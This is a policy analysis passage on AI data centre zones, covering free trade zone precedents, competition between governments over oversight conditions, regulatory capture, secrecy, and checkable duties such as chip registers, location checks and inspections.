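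Barcelona's zone was the first to earn a certificate, with no faults found, but it had volunteered for the pilot. None of the four countries in the RUSI study belongs to the OECD or had signed up to the Recommendation, although the OECD and EUIPO had named Panama, Singapore and the UAE as important transit points for counterfeit goods. The review does not measure whether smuggling or counterfeiting fell, so the remedies remain largely untested.

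Stricter checks may not drive business away. At World Customs Organization workshops, zone operators and companies repeatedly said that more customs involvement would make zones more competitive. Speaking to customs officials may have influenced their answers, but a zone's bad reputation does hurt honest traders. At a workshop in Panama City, participants complained that a blanket "high-risk" label on Panama's zones made it harder for businesses to use them.

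### From containers to workloads

The history of free zones suggests that a boundary helps authorities police a zone only if someone inside it has a duty to inspect, access to the relevant information and enough staff. If the same is true of computing, officials in a data centre zone without such an inspector will know little more about the data centres' customers than an ordinary planning office does. If the zone has an inspector, officials should sometimes find false declarations or undisclosed customers, and act on them.

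Customs methods suit the chips themselves fairly well. An officer can count processors as they arrive, check them against a stock list and return later to see whether they are still there. This would help against the kind of diversion in Southeast Asia that worries American officials.

Workloads are much harder to inspect than the contents of a sealed container, which stay the same until someone opens it. A data centre can switch jobs within the hour, and its customer may be abroad and never send anything through the gate. An inspector who made four one-day surprise visits a year to a 500-megawatt site would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being there during an eight-day training run. Even then, the inspector would see only running servers, and would need access to the operator's systems, and possibly to a customer's confidential code, to learn what they were doing.

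Computing is easier to police than physical goods such as handbags in one respect, because it leaves records as it happens. Cloud providers already keep usage logs, and an auditor with a year of them could look for every large job in a single visit. The World Customs Organization similarly recommends audits because companies can keep and process goods in a zone for so long that checks at the gate miss most of what they do. The operator would have to keep the logs long enough, and the auditor would need a way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

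The number of companies is also more manageable in a data centre zone. Panama's regulator had thousands of traders to supervise in Colón, while a large AI campus may have one operator and a handful of major customers, so a small team could get to know all of them. But a customer may be renting the chips on behalf of someone else. Eight of the 12 governments in the OECD's review required companies in a zone to say whom a client was acting for. A compute register would need the same rule to trace a chain of subleases like the one reported at Abilene.

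Data centre operators could also end up in Megastar's position. If the law punishes operators only for what they knew about a dangerous or illegal training run, they are safer not asking what their customers are training.

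## Are governments now loosening conditions to win data centres?

Governments are loosening some conditions and tightening others. India has offered foreign cloud companies a two-decade tax exemption on much of their income, and the United States has shortened environmental reviews. But Thailand has introduced minimum standards, and in November American voters opposed data centres in almost every local vote on them. There is no clear public case of a government weakening an AI rule to win a data centre, though few such rules exist.

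### When would a government drop a condition?

Suppose a developer is choosing between two countries, A and B, for a 1-gigawatt AI campus. Each government is considering making the owner keep a chip register and check its customers. This would cost the owner $10 million a year, equivalent to about $80 million paid upfront.

A has the better site, perhaps because of cheaper power, better access to chips, stronger security or faster permits. A's lead is how much this advantage is worth to the developer. Both governments most want to host the campus with the duty, but would rather host it without the duty than lose the campus.

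| A's duty | B's duty | Where the developer builds if A's lead is $1 billion | Where it builds if A's lead is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | A | A |
| Keeps | Drops | A | B |
| Drops | Keeps | A | A |
| Drops | Drops | A | A |

If A's lead is $1 billion, A wins the campus whatever either government does, so A can safely keep the duty and B has no reason to drop its own.

If the lead is only $50 million, B can win the campus by dropping the duty, because moving there would save the developer $80 million and cost it $50 million. A then has to drop the duty to win the campus back. After that, neither government can do better on its own, because A would lose the campus if it restored the duty, and B can't win the campus whatever it does. The campus ends up in A, as it would have if both had kept the duty, but now there is no register.

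A common minimum solves this problem. If both countries must require the register, the developer still chooses A, which gets the campus and keeps the register. B is no worse off than if both had dropped the requirement. But B could still win the campus by quietly not enforcing it, so somebody has to check that both countries do. The agreement also has to include every country with a site almost as good as A's. If a third country had no register and a site worth only $50 million less, the developer would go there. A group of countries can keep any duty that costs the developer less than the difference in value between the best site inside the group and the best one outside.

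The differences between competing sites are probably large enough that requiring a chip register would not change where a campus is built. If opening six months sooner is worth $3.5 billion, the register costs the owner about as much as four days' delay, and few sites are so evenly matched. But strict security measures that cut the campus's output by 4 per cent would cost about $3.7 billion upfront, so even a country that could open the campus six months sooner might lose it by insisting on them.

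In the model, both governments know the lead. In practice, the developer knows much better than they do how the two sites compare, so it can threaten to leave over a duty it would actually accept. A government may also care more about a condition than about the campus, for instance because voters would punish it for hosting a data centre that raised their bills. Such a government won't drop the condition even if a rival does.

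### Tax breaks

In the model, a tax break is a duty with a negative cost. B can offer one to make up for a worse site, and A may then have to match it.

India's budget for 2026–27 included a very long one. PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a background paper from the government's press office, explains that foreign cloud companies can serve the rest of the world from Indian data centres until 2047 without paying Indian tax on that income. PIB says openly that countries are competing for large data centres. The original offer had four main conditions:

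- the government had to "notify" the foreign company, meaning name it officially as eligible;
- the foreign company had to buy its data centre services from an Indian company operating in India;
- the IT ministry had to notify the data centre;
- the foreign company had to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which would pay tax as usual.

The Indian data centre company also pays tax. Suppose it belongs to the foreign cloud company and spends $100 million a year running the site. Under the budget's proposal, the tax authorities would accept, without detailed checks, a profit of 15 per cent of its costs and tax that $15 million. If the foreign cloud company made $200 million by selling the computing to customers in Europe, India would tax none of it.

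In March, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman defended the tax holiday by pointing to its "structural conditionalities", according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). Less than five months later, the government proposed dropping some of those conditions. According to *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a summary by the legislative research group PRS India, the government would no longer have to name the foreign company or the data centre in an official notification, and the data centre would no longer need to belong to an approved scheme. Its Indian operator could also lease the site instead of owning it. ANI's *Parliament Clears Taxation Bill; No UPI MDR for Small Traders* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill on 10 August, six days after the government introduced it.

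The Indian technology industry had asked for something like this. In Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026), the trade association Nasscom says it has argued that the tax break should not become "an approval heavy scheme" or a way to impose unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing.

India therefore comes close to what would be the best support for the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis: a government dropping an oversight term after investors object. But the approvals concerned tax, and nothing suggests that officials planned to use them to oversee computing. Removing them also lets companies rely on published rules and gives officials less room for favouritism. Still, the IT ministry lost a chance to ask each data centre about its chips before the centre received a two-decade benefit.

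American states compete on tax too. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has for years exempted data centre servers from sales tax for companies that invest at least $150 million and create enough well-paid jobs. Like India's remaining conditions, these requirements are about the local economy.

However, several governments now want data centres to pay more of their own energy costs, as the American permitting law of December 2026 requires. Xinhua's *Thailand tightens data center screening against 4-pillar framework* (2026) reports that Thailand has approved a separate electricity tariff for data centres, based on the cost of supplying them, and security deposits for companies applying for a grid connection. Tax breaks may be easier to defend politically than higher electricity bills, because everybody gets a bill and few voters notice tax breaks.

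### Environmental review and local consent

The American permitting law is also the clearest recent example of a government loosening environmental review. According to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026), it sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permits and gives developers more protection against lawsuits. It also limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines. Over the summer, the Environmental Protection Agency had already exempted off-grid gas plants that power data centres from some rules on pollutants that cause acid rain.

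The law leaves most of the power to refuse a data centre with state and local authorities. Developers build the vast majority of data centres on private land, so they still need permission from these authorities. Many voters want the authorities to be stricter.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local votes on data centres on 3 November. Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of them, approving 27 restrictive measures and defeating 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews. The 27 approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, will require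 large data centres seeking certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees to the community.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that energy bills and land use were among voters' main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions pollution. None of the types of measure Bonatesta lists deals with chips, customers or AI models.

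Towns are more likely to hold such votes where residents are already angry, so the results exaggerate how strongly Americans oppose data centres. But opposition is widespread. Liu and colleagues cite a Pew survey from September in which about three in five Americans said they wouldn't want a new data centre in their community. They also cite Data Center Watch, a monitoring project, which found that at least 106 data centres stalled or failed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. Companies had planned to invest about $198 billion in them. New governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing development or adding restrictions.

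This pressure may make data centres slightly easier to observe. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon has stopped using confidentiality agreements for planned projects to shed its reputation for secrecy. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer communities more visible benefits, such as roads, schools or hospital improvements. A town could also ask for a chip register, but its residents would gain much less from that than from a new school.

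South Korea's fast-track law for AI data centres may become stricter before it takes effect in March 2027. The law lets companies apply for several permits together through the science ministry and gives sites outside the Seoul region special treatment when officials assess their effect on the grid. Companies still need an ordinary building permit. *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an amendment from ten members of parliament that would add a second local permit for large new data centres and major expansions. Mayors or governors would have to publish the plans, consult residents and the science minister, and consider effects on homes, schools and disaster management.

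The amendment began with complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a district of Seoul where four data centres are running and companies plan nine more, some of them next to schools. Companies object that another permit would make projects less predictable unless the law also set clear criteria and deadlines. The amendment leaves the size threshold to a later decree, so it might cover the sites in Yeongdeungpo or only much larger ones elsewhere. The permit would give local governments real power over construction, but they would review a data centre's effects on the neighbourhood rather than the computing done there.

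### Thailand's new framework

Thailand changed direction within a few months. Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 34 data centre and data hosting projects worth about $21 billion since 2025, and in July was speeding up a programme to coordinate permits for major investments. Data centres granted investment promotion already had to fill at least half of their executive and specialist jobs with Thai nationals within three years.

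On 4 September Thailand's government paused 166 data centre projects, including 49 under construction, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026). Developers had been applying separately to electricity companies, water authorities and building regulators, so no agency could see a project's full effect. Official records listed some data centres as other kinds of business, such as warehouses.

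Thailand's cabinet approved a new framework for data centres on 10 November. Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026) describes minimum standards for environmental and social effects, water, power and location, along with a one-stop service to speed up approvals. To get approval, operators must also offer jobs, training and benefits for local businesses. The digital ministry will build a dashboard showing the number and locations of all data centres in the country.

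The rules become stricter as data centres get bigger. A Thai-language report on the cabinet's decision (ThaiPublica, 2026) describes seven tiers based on electricity demand. The new one-stop service won't supervise sites below 0.5 megawatts. Those between 0.5 and 20 megawatts must follow a code of practice and can still operate in commercial areas, while larger ones must be in industrial zones. The government still has to consult on the details.

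Thailand's new rules are easier on older projects. *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that existing data centres have a year to comply. The draft submitted to the cabinet allowed projects that had applied for permission before 11 August to go ahead, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site.

Thailand was probably able to do this because so many companies wanted to build there. In late October, seven weeks after the pause, officials still counted more than 100 prospective operators. Real demand may be lower. Finance Minister Ekniti Nitithanprapas said that some applicants had reserved electricity or obtained construction permits to resell them. New applications should open in early 2027, and the number of developers who then pay a deposit will be a better guide to how much investment Thailand has lost because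 of the rules.

The framework does not mention chips, customers or AI models, but the dashboard could help to oversee computing. A data centre needs more than half a megawatt, which is enough for about 360 H100s, to reach the American remote access rule's threshold for serving Chinese customers, so the dashboard should show every site in Thailand that could reach it. American or Thai officials would then know which sites to ask about. The digital minister's proposal for the dashboard covered each project's location, status, water, electricity and planning rules, so officials would need to get information about the hardware and its users from the operators.

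### Has any government traded away AI oversight?

The repeal of Executive Order 14141 comes closest to a government loosening conditions to win data centres, since its replacement dropped the duty to help the government test models. But Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policies, so the repeal was probably not a concession to win a particular data centre from a rival.

Weakening a national AI law would often do little to attract a data centre. The EU's AI Act covers any model that a developer sells in Europe, so relaxing its rules on training would give a campus in Spain no advantage over one in Texas. Governments competing for data centres have more reason to relax duties that a developer can avoid by building elsewhere. Two such duties to monitor are the security test in Britain's Data Centre Covenant and Malaysia's proposed chip declarations.

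Recent changes to such duties have mostly made them stricter. Britain added its security test in October, Malaysia began to consider chip declarations in November, and the American remote access rule took effect the same month. The American rule works somewhat like the common minimum in the model, because no host country can attract Chinese customers by waiving it. A host could still compete by doing little to find violations.

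Companies' public complaints also give little sign that AI rules drive their choice of site. Nasscom objected to approvals and to conditions on investment, capacity and sourcing, while the Korean companies worried about unclear criteria and deadlines. Both wanted speed and predictability. This evidence is weak, because hardly any site comes with AI duties for companies to object to, and a developer attracted by weak oversight would have little reason to say so publicly.

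Southeast Asia may soon provide a better test. If Malaysia required chip declarations and Thailand did not, developers' choices between them would show how much the requirement mattered. Both countries are on the American rule's list of risky destinations, so that rule would be less likely to explain a preference for one over the other. Researchers would still have to account for Thailand's new environmental standards and the countries' different power supplies.

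### Should states keep data centres out of economic zones?

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls on states to exclude data centres from their existing special economic zone laws wherever those laws would give the centres favourable tax terms. Its proposal, *Prohibit the Application of Existing Special Economic Zones to Data Center Development*, is part of the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025), a set of policies mainly meant to stop, slow and restrict data centre development.

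AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that companies receive lucrative tax breaks in zones meant to help depressed areas, but that residents rarely benefit and have no good way to hold the companies to account. The institute also warns that AI companies and some states are promoting new zones as a way to build data centres faster.

The economic part of this argument is fairly strong. Tax concessions often did little to help older zones grow, and data centres create few permanent jobs for the money they cost. The proposal has a disadvantage for oversight of computing, because a state that grants no tax break can't threaten to withdraw it from a company that hides its chips or customers. But states have not used their tax breaks for this purpose, so they would lose only a potential means of oversight. The toolkit covers AI regulation separately.

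A state that ended its tax break alone might also lose projects to its neighbours, unless its sites were good enough to make up for the loss. If all the states in a region ended theirs together, most data centres would probably go to the same places as before and the states would collect more tax. Such agreements are possible but fragile. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move jobs across their border in the Kansas City area. Kansas later offered public bonds to attract the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team, from Missouri.

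### Would delay send compute to less accountable places?

Developers and their supporters can reply that if one place delays a data centre, the computing will move somewhere with weaker oversight. President Trump made a related argument for the permitting law, presenting it as a way to help the United States compete with China, according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026).

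Enough computing is at stake to take the argument seriously. If the $198 billion of stalled American projects includes the cost of chips, it would pay for about 4.5 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. That is similar to the combined IT power of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data. But Data Center Watch's total includes projects that are only delayed, and it doesn't show where the others went. Many may have moved to another county or state, where the federal rules are the same. They couldn't easily move to China, because American export controls restrict which chips they could take.

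Moving a data centre abroad doesn't always reduce what the American government knows about it. A US company that uses the exemption for its chips in Johor, Malaysia, must report monthly to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The federal requirement to report large clusters in Texas ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. American officials could inspect the Texas campus much more easily than the Johor one if they had the legal power, but they might start with better information about the Johor one.

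The argument is also much stronger against long delays than against conditions. A chip register that costs the owner as much as four days' delay is unlikely to send many developers abroad, and a state could offer a faster permit to those that accept it. A six-month moratorium like those Maine voters approved would cost the owner of a gigawatt campus about $3.5 billion, and the owner could easily decide to build elsewhere as a result.

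## Who oversees a zone whose promoters need it to succeed?

If a state offers faster permits to developers that keep a chip register, somebody has to check the register. The agency that runs the zone is the obvious candidate because it already deals with developers every week, but it also has to attract them and show ministers that the zone is working, so it has reasons not to look too closely. Over time it may come to serve the industry it should oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. The usual remedy is a separate inspectorate. The United States created one for nuclear power in 1974, which removed the formal conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it but did not make the regulator immune to pressure.

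Suppose a zone authority has promised its minister 500 megawatts of AI capacity by 2030. One of its inspectors finds that the largest operator has 20,000 undeclared chips and rents them to a customer missing from the register. The authority could refuse the operator's next expansion, but it would miss its target. Or it could treat the problem as a clerical error and ask for a corrected form. Officials may well choose the second option even if nobody bribes them, because they get credit for a campus when it opens, whereas the harm from a stolen or dangerous model might come years later, in another country.

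Some current plans would combine promotion and oversight. Britain's Ministerial Control Centre "will use the power of the state to accelerate time to power" for data centres that meet the Covenant's five tests, according to government text quoted in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026). If the centre also decides who passes, ministers will be judging projects they are trying to speed up. IFP wants a single American "czar" to find land, shorten permits and work with companies on security, while maintaining environmental and security standards.

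### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, American law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to decide whether the plants were safe. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers warned in a letter that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the letter from the public and issued a construction permit two months later.

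Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. A loose metal plate caused the accident and nobody was injured, so it doesn't prove that the advisers were right. But the AEC had people who could see a risk, and it went ahead before they were satisfied.

The conflict also affected research. The division that developed new reactors controlled much of the safety research budget, and its director gave priority to a future type of reactor over the ones companies were already building. When tests in the early 1970s raised doubts about emergency cooling, the AEC's regulators depended on that division for better evidence. In the mid-1960s, the AEC had updated its study of the worst possible accident and found that larger reactors could do much more damage, but it did not release the results until 1973.

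Congress abolished the AEC the following year and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office and no duty to promote nuclear power. Another agency took over the development of nuclear energy and weapons, and it became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Most of the regulatory staff and rules moved to the NRC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to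 the delay largely to reduce the owner's losses.

A separate regulator can also be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for power plants that never get built. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

The split also left a gap, because the Department of Energy still regulates nuclear safety at most of its own sites. At the four sites it has chosen for private data centres, it would also have to enforce any duties about computing while trying to get the campuses running quickly.

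### Who did British ministers meet?

Regulatory capture can start before there is anything to inspect, if officials design a programme mainly with the companies that want to use it. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) examines who had access to the people behind Britain's AI Growth Zones, using the transparency returns of 11 departments, which list the meetings of ministers and senior civil servants. From July 2024 to June 2026, 84 per cent of ministers' stakeholder meetings about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations, and they met two community groups only after the government had decided to put a zone in their area.

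The report also gives a figure of 79.3 per cent. EuropeanPowell (2026), a Substack writer who advised on the report, says in *Zoned by the Applicants* that this is the share of organisations in the meetings that were businesses. The 137 businesses appeared 242 times, which implies about 305 appearances by all organisations. A round table with ten companies would therefore count ten times as much as a long private meeting with one, so the figure is a poor measure of influence.

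In the three months before the government published its main policy paper on the zones, all 30 stakeholders whom ministers met on AI infrastructure were businesses. Ministers planning any large building programme would mostly meet the companies that might build it, though not necessarily only those companies, and it is hard to know what share would be normal.

DSIT, which has since been disbanded, did tell Novara Media in July that it had engaged with environmental groups through channels including correspondence and conferences, but it didn't allow the outlet to attribute the comment. *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) reports that the department then refused two freedom of information requests for details, because even checking would take more than 24 hours of work. Smoke asked 20 large environmental organisations, and none of the nine that replied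 had taken part in a consultation. This makes the claim doubtful, but the returns can't disprove it, because they don't record letters or conferences.

UK ministers don't have to report emails, WhatsApp messages or impromptu calls from lobbyists, and special advisers don't have to declare their meetings at all, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026).

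Companies have influenced the government's figures as well as its schedule. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by Spotlight on Corruption revealed that this was DSIT's estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money that anyone had committed. DSIT also acknowledged that the developer had supplied the estimate of 5,000 jobs, which DSIT then scaled down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. An agency that relies on a developer's job forecasts may be tempted to rely on the developer's chip counts too.

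Irish officials faced a similar accusation over a study by the consultancy KPMG of data centres' economic value. The Irish Times' *Department of Enterprise denies trying to ‘predetermine’ conclusions of data centre study* (2026) reports that the officials sought changes so that the study would present a "strong narrative" for data centres beyond 2030. The minister said there was "nothing underhanded" about the changes, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026).

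Promoters can also take credit for projects that were already planned. Ten data centres in the North East had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone there. Similarly, *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) found that when American governors chose areas for Opportunity Zones, a tax scheme for poorer places, they favoured those where developers were already planning construction. A minister who overestimates what a zone has achieved will probably be more reluctant to risk upsetting its tenants.

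Officials may also hope to work for those tenants one day. Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 former ministers and senior civil servants hired by AI companies. EuropeanPowell names two with links to the zones. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that recommended the zones, joined Anthropic as a lobbyist in August 2026, and DSIT's director of AI opportunities, Imran Shafi, joined the data centre company Nscale in 2025. Neither move shows that anyone did a company a favour, and governments also need to recruit people who understand the industry.

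*Zoned Out* is mainly about communities and the environment, so it gives only indirect evidence about oversight of computing. Transparency International UK offers more direct evidence. It examined 103 AI-related lobbying meetings held with Scottish ministers and members of parliament since 2022. Lobbyists argued for more AI or AI infrastructure in 63 per cent of the meetings, while 9 per cent included discussion of AI's risks.

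### Secrecy

Outsiders can check a promoter's work only if they can find out what it agreed to. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent freedom of information requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 had signed at least one non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a data centre company. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* says these agreements often cover a project's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name.

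Pennsylvania allows a rough comparison between fast-tracked and ordinary projects. For *'Out of the conversation'* (Turner, 2026), the news outlet The Center Square asked 30 municipalities with data centre proposals for any non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Four of the nine fast-tracked projects had one, and officials responsible for a fifth stopped answering. Nearly all the other municipalities said they had signed none. The fast track probably didn't cause the difference, because it was meant for the most important projects, and these often involved large companies such as Amazon, which may ask for secrecy anywhere. Still, residents could learn less about the fast-tracked projects, which got the most help from the state, than about the others.

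Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. They may not want rivals to learn their plans or landowners to raise prices, and some argue that NDAs help them avoid breaking insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. These reasons mostly disappear once a company has bought the land and announced the project.

Public bodies sometimes keep the details of data centre projects secret. When the Roanoke Rambler, a local news site, asked for Google's water contracts in Botetourt County, Virginia, the water authority blacked out the amounts (WVTF, *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements*, 2026). It released the figures only after months of dispute and thousands of dollars in legal bills, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government. In Scotland, the government's international investment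 arm asked for talks with developers to stay private, according to its emails (Dobson, *A Scottish Government agency held talks with developers*, 2026).

IFP's idea of classifying some environmental reviews could make secrecy much harder to challenge. One precedent it cites is *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about whether the US Navy had to publish an environmental assessment for a site where it might store nuclear weapons. The court ruled that the Navy had to consider the environmental effects, but that judges could not check whether it had, because the relevant facts were secret. A promoter with the same protection could approve a data centre without anyone outside government being able to tell how carefully it had reviewed the environmental effects.

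### What really needs to be secret?

Security and public oversight conflict less than this proposal implies, because oversight often doesn't require the information that must be kept secret. Spies would benefit from network plans, guard rotas and a list of unrepaired weaknesses, none of which residents need. Residents want to know about water, noise, generators and electricity, and foreign governments can already see some of this in satellite images.

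Electricity figures matter most for overseeing the computing. But in Europe, technology companies have successfully lobbied for legal provisions that hide individual data centres' energy and water use, according to IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing*.

Security and public scrutiny conflict when information would help both an attacker and a critic. If an inspector found that a data centre could not protect a frontier model, publishing the result would show thieves where to go. Keeping it secret would let the owner put off expensive repairs, and a promoter of the zone might allow the delay. Publishing customers' names poses a similar problem, since they show which buildings hold the most valuable models. Officials could delay publication until the owner has fixed the weakness, or give the details to inspectors and a legislative committee with security clearance.

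Restricting information to officials makes their independence more important. A journalist or rival company may notice if a zone authority ignores a public register, but only people with clearance can object if it ignores a classified one. They need to be able to do so without the promoter's permission.

### When a region can't afford to lose a site

An independent local inspector may still hesitate to punish a company whose taxes help pay for local schools. In some Virginia localities, data centres provide as much as 31 per cent of local tax revenue, according to a state commission cited by WYDaily (2025). Suppose one campus pays half of the data centre taxes in a county with that share. If the owner moved the campus elsewhere, the county would lose about 15 per cent of its revenue. The county could also lose a lot of revenue if the owner only installed its next set of chips elsewhere, because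 much of the money comes from taxes on business property.

Governments can also come to depend on the computing, for example through the NHS access requested in Britain's Covenant. If hospitals relied on one campus, a regulator that wanted to suspend its operator would first have to find somewhere else to run the hospitals' systems. The access would benefit the public, but it could also protect the operator from punishment.

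Promoters can change their minds, though. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, launched the state's fast track in 2024, but in August 2026 he removed data centres from it and banned agencies under his control from using NDAs for them. This was probably easier while many of the projects were still plans, because a state that already depended on their taxes would have had more to lose.

### The case for a specialist central body

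Supporters of a central authority can reply that separating promotion from oversight is pointless if the overseers don't understand the computing. A rural planning office may deal with one large data centre in a decade, and it's unlikely to employ anyone who can read a cluster's usage logs. Chad Schnee, a Pennsylvania lawyer who specialises in public records, told Turner that a municipality under pressure from developers might sign whatever they give it. A national body could hire specialists, compare sites and notice when several were working on the same training run. It would also depend less on any single campus for revenue.

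This argument supports central oversight more strongly than it supports giving the job to the promoter. The AEC knew more about reactors than any local council, but it still overrode its advisers on Fermi 1. When Congress split the AEC, its regulatory experts moved to the NRC. Separation is harder for a small country, which may have only a dozen people able to audit a frontier cluster and would struggle to staff two agencies. Such a country could put them all in the inspectorate and let the promoter ask them for advice.

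Central governments may not have the knowledge advantage yet, either. The Green Party's deputy leader, Rachel Millward, says a freedom of information request showed that the British government doesn't know what existing data centres are used for (Barber, 2026, *Green Party accuses Labour of being 'charmed by corporate lobbyists'*). This is a political opponent's description of the response, but Parliament could easily test it by asking the Cabinet Office, which has taken over AI policy, and the relevant planning offices to name the operator, main customers and approximate number of chips at each of the same 20 sites.

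Officials who know the answers may still not act on them, so comparing enforcement would be more informative. An outside team could re-inspect random samples of sites that promoters and separate inspectorates had already checked. If the promoters missed no more violations than the inspectorates and punished them as heavily, there would be little reason to split promotion from inspection. A count of fines alone would be as ambiguous as the low count of seizures in free trade zones. Researchers should also check how often managers overrule their inspectors, and whether they do so more often when the company is a large local taxpayer.

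## What terms would make a zone help oversight, and could they be checked?

Inspectors can only find breaches of written duties. Eight duties are worth considering for a data centre zone, and officials could check most of them now with ordinary methods such as stock counts, audits and unannounced visits. Officials still can't prove what a chip has computed if its owner wants to deceive them, but research from 2026 suggests that hiding a large training run from power metering would be expensive.

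The table gives rough costs for a 500-megawatt site. The readiness ratings come from Ansari, who classed 20 hardware-level measures as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. Ansari did not rate security standards or incident reports, so the ratings for those two are this report's own judgements.

| Term | What officials check | Who supplies the information | Cost | Readiness | What it misses |
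|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Type, number and owner of chips | Operator | Shares a compliance team costing about $10 million a year | Near-term | What the chips are doing |
| Customer checks | Identity and ownership | Operator and resellers | Same team | Near-term | Work split between providers |
| Location checks | Distance from known servers | Chips themselves | Under $1 million over several years for a whole network | Near-term | Remote users |
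| Training reports | Total FLOP and sites used | Developer | Staff time | Deployable; counters on chips need research | Fine-tuning and later use |
| Security standard | Resistance to attack | Independent testers | Possibly over $200 million a year | Good against ordinary criminals, poor against states | Misuse by the developer |
| Incident reports | Thefts, intrusions, models out of control | Operator and developer | Staff time | Deployable | Whatever nobody notices |
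| Inspectors | Chips, logs and meters | Inspectorate | About $3 million a year for six people | Deployable | Events between visits |
| Power to suspend | Whether the work stops | Operator, on orders | Up to $500 million in rent per month | Deployable; automatic off-switches need research | Copies of the model elsewhere |

### Counting the chips and locating them

The operator should list each chip's serial number and location in the building so that the register is easy to check. Belfield suggests giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and auditing the records at random.

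Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. A 500-megawatt site could hold about 208,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. If 1 per cent were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of detecting 300 missing processors, enough to reach the threshold in the American remote access rule, inspectors would need to check about 2,100. They would have to choose the chips themselves and make each one identify itself electronically, because anyone can copy a serial number onto a label. They should also pick racks at random and check that the chips in them are in the register, since an operator would leave secret chips off it.

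Location checks can run between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, while a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system. The method should be good at detecting chips smuggled to another country, but it would be poor at distinguishing two campuses a few kilometres apart.

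The US Congress is considering chip tracking under the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

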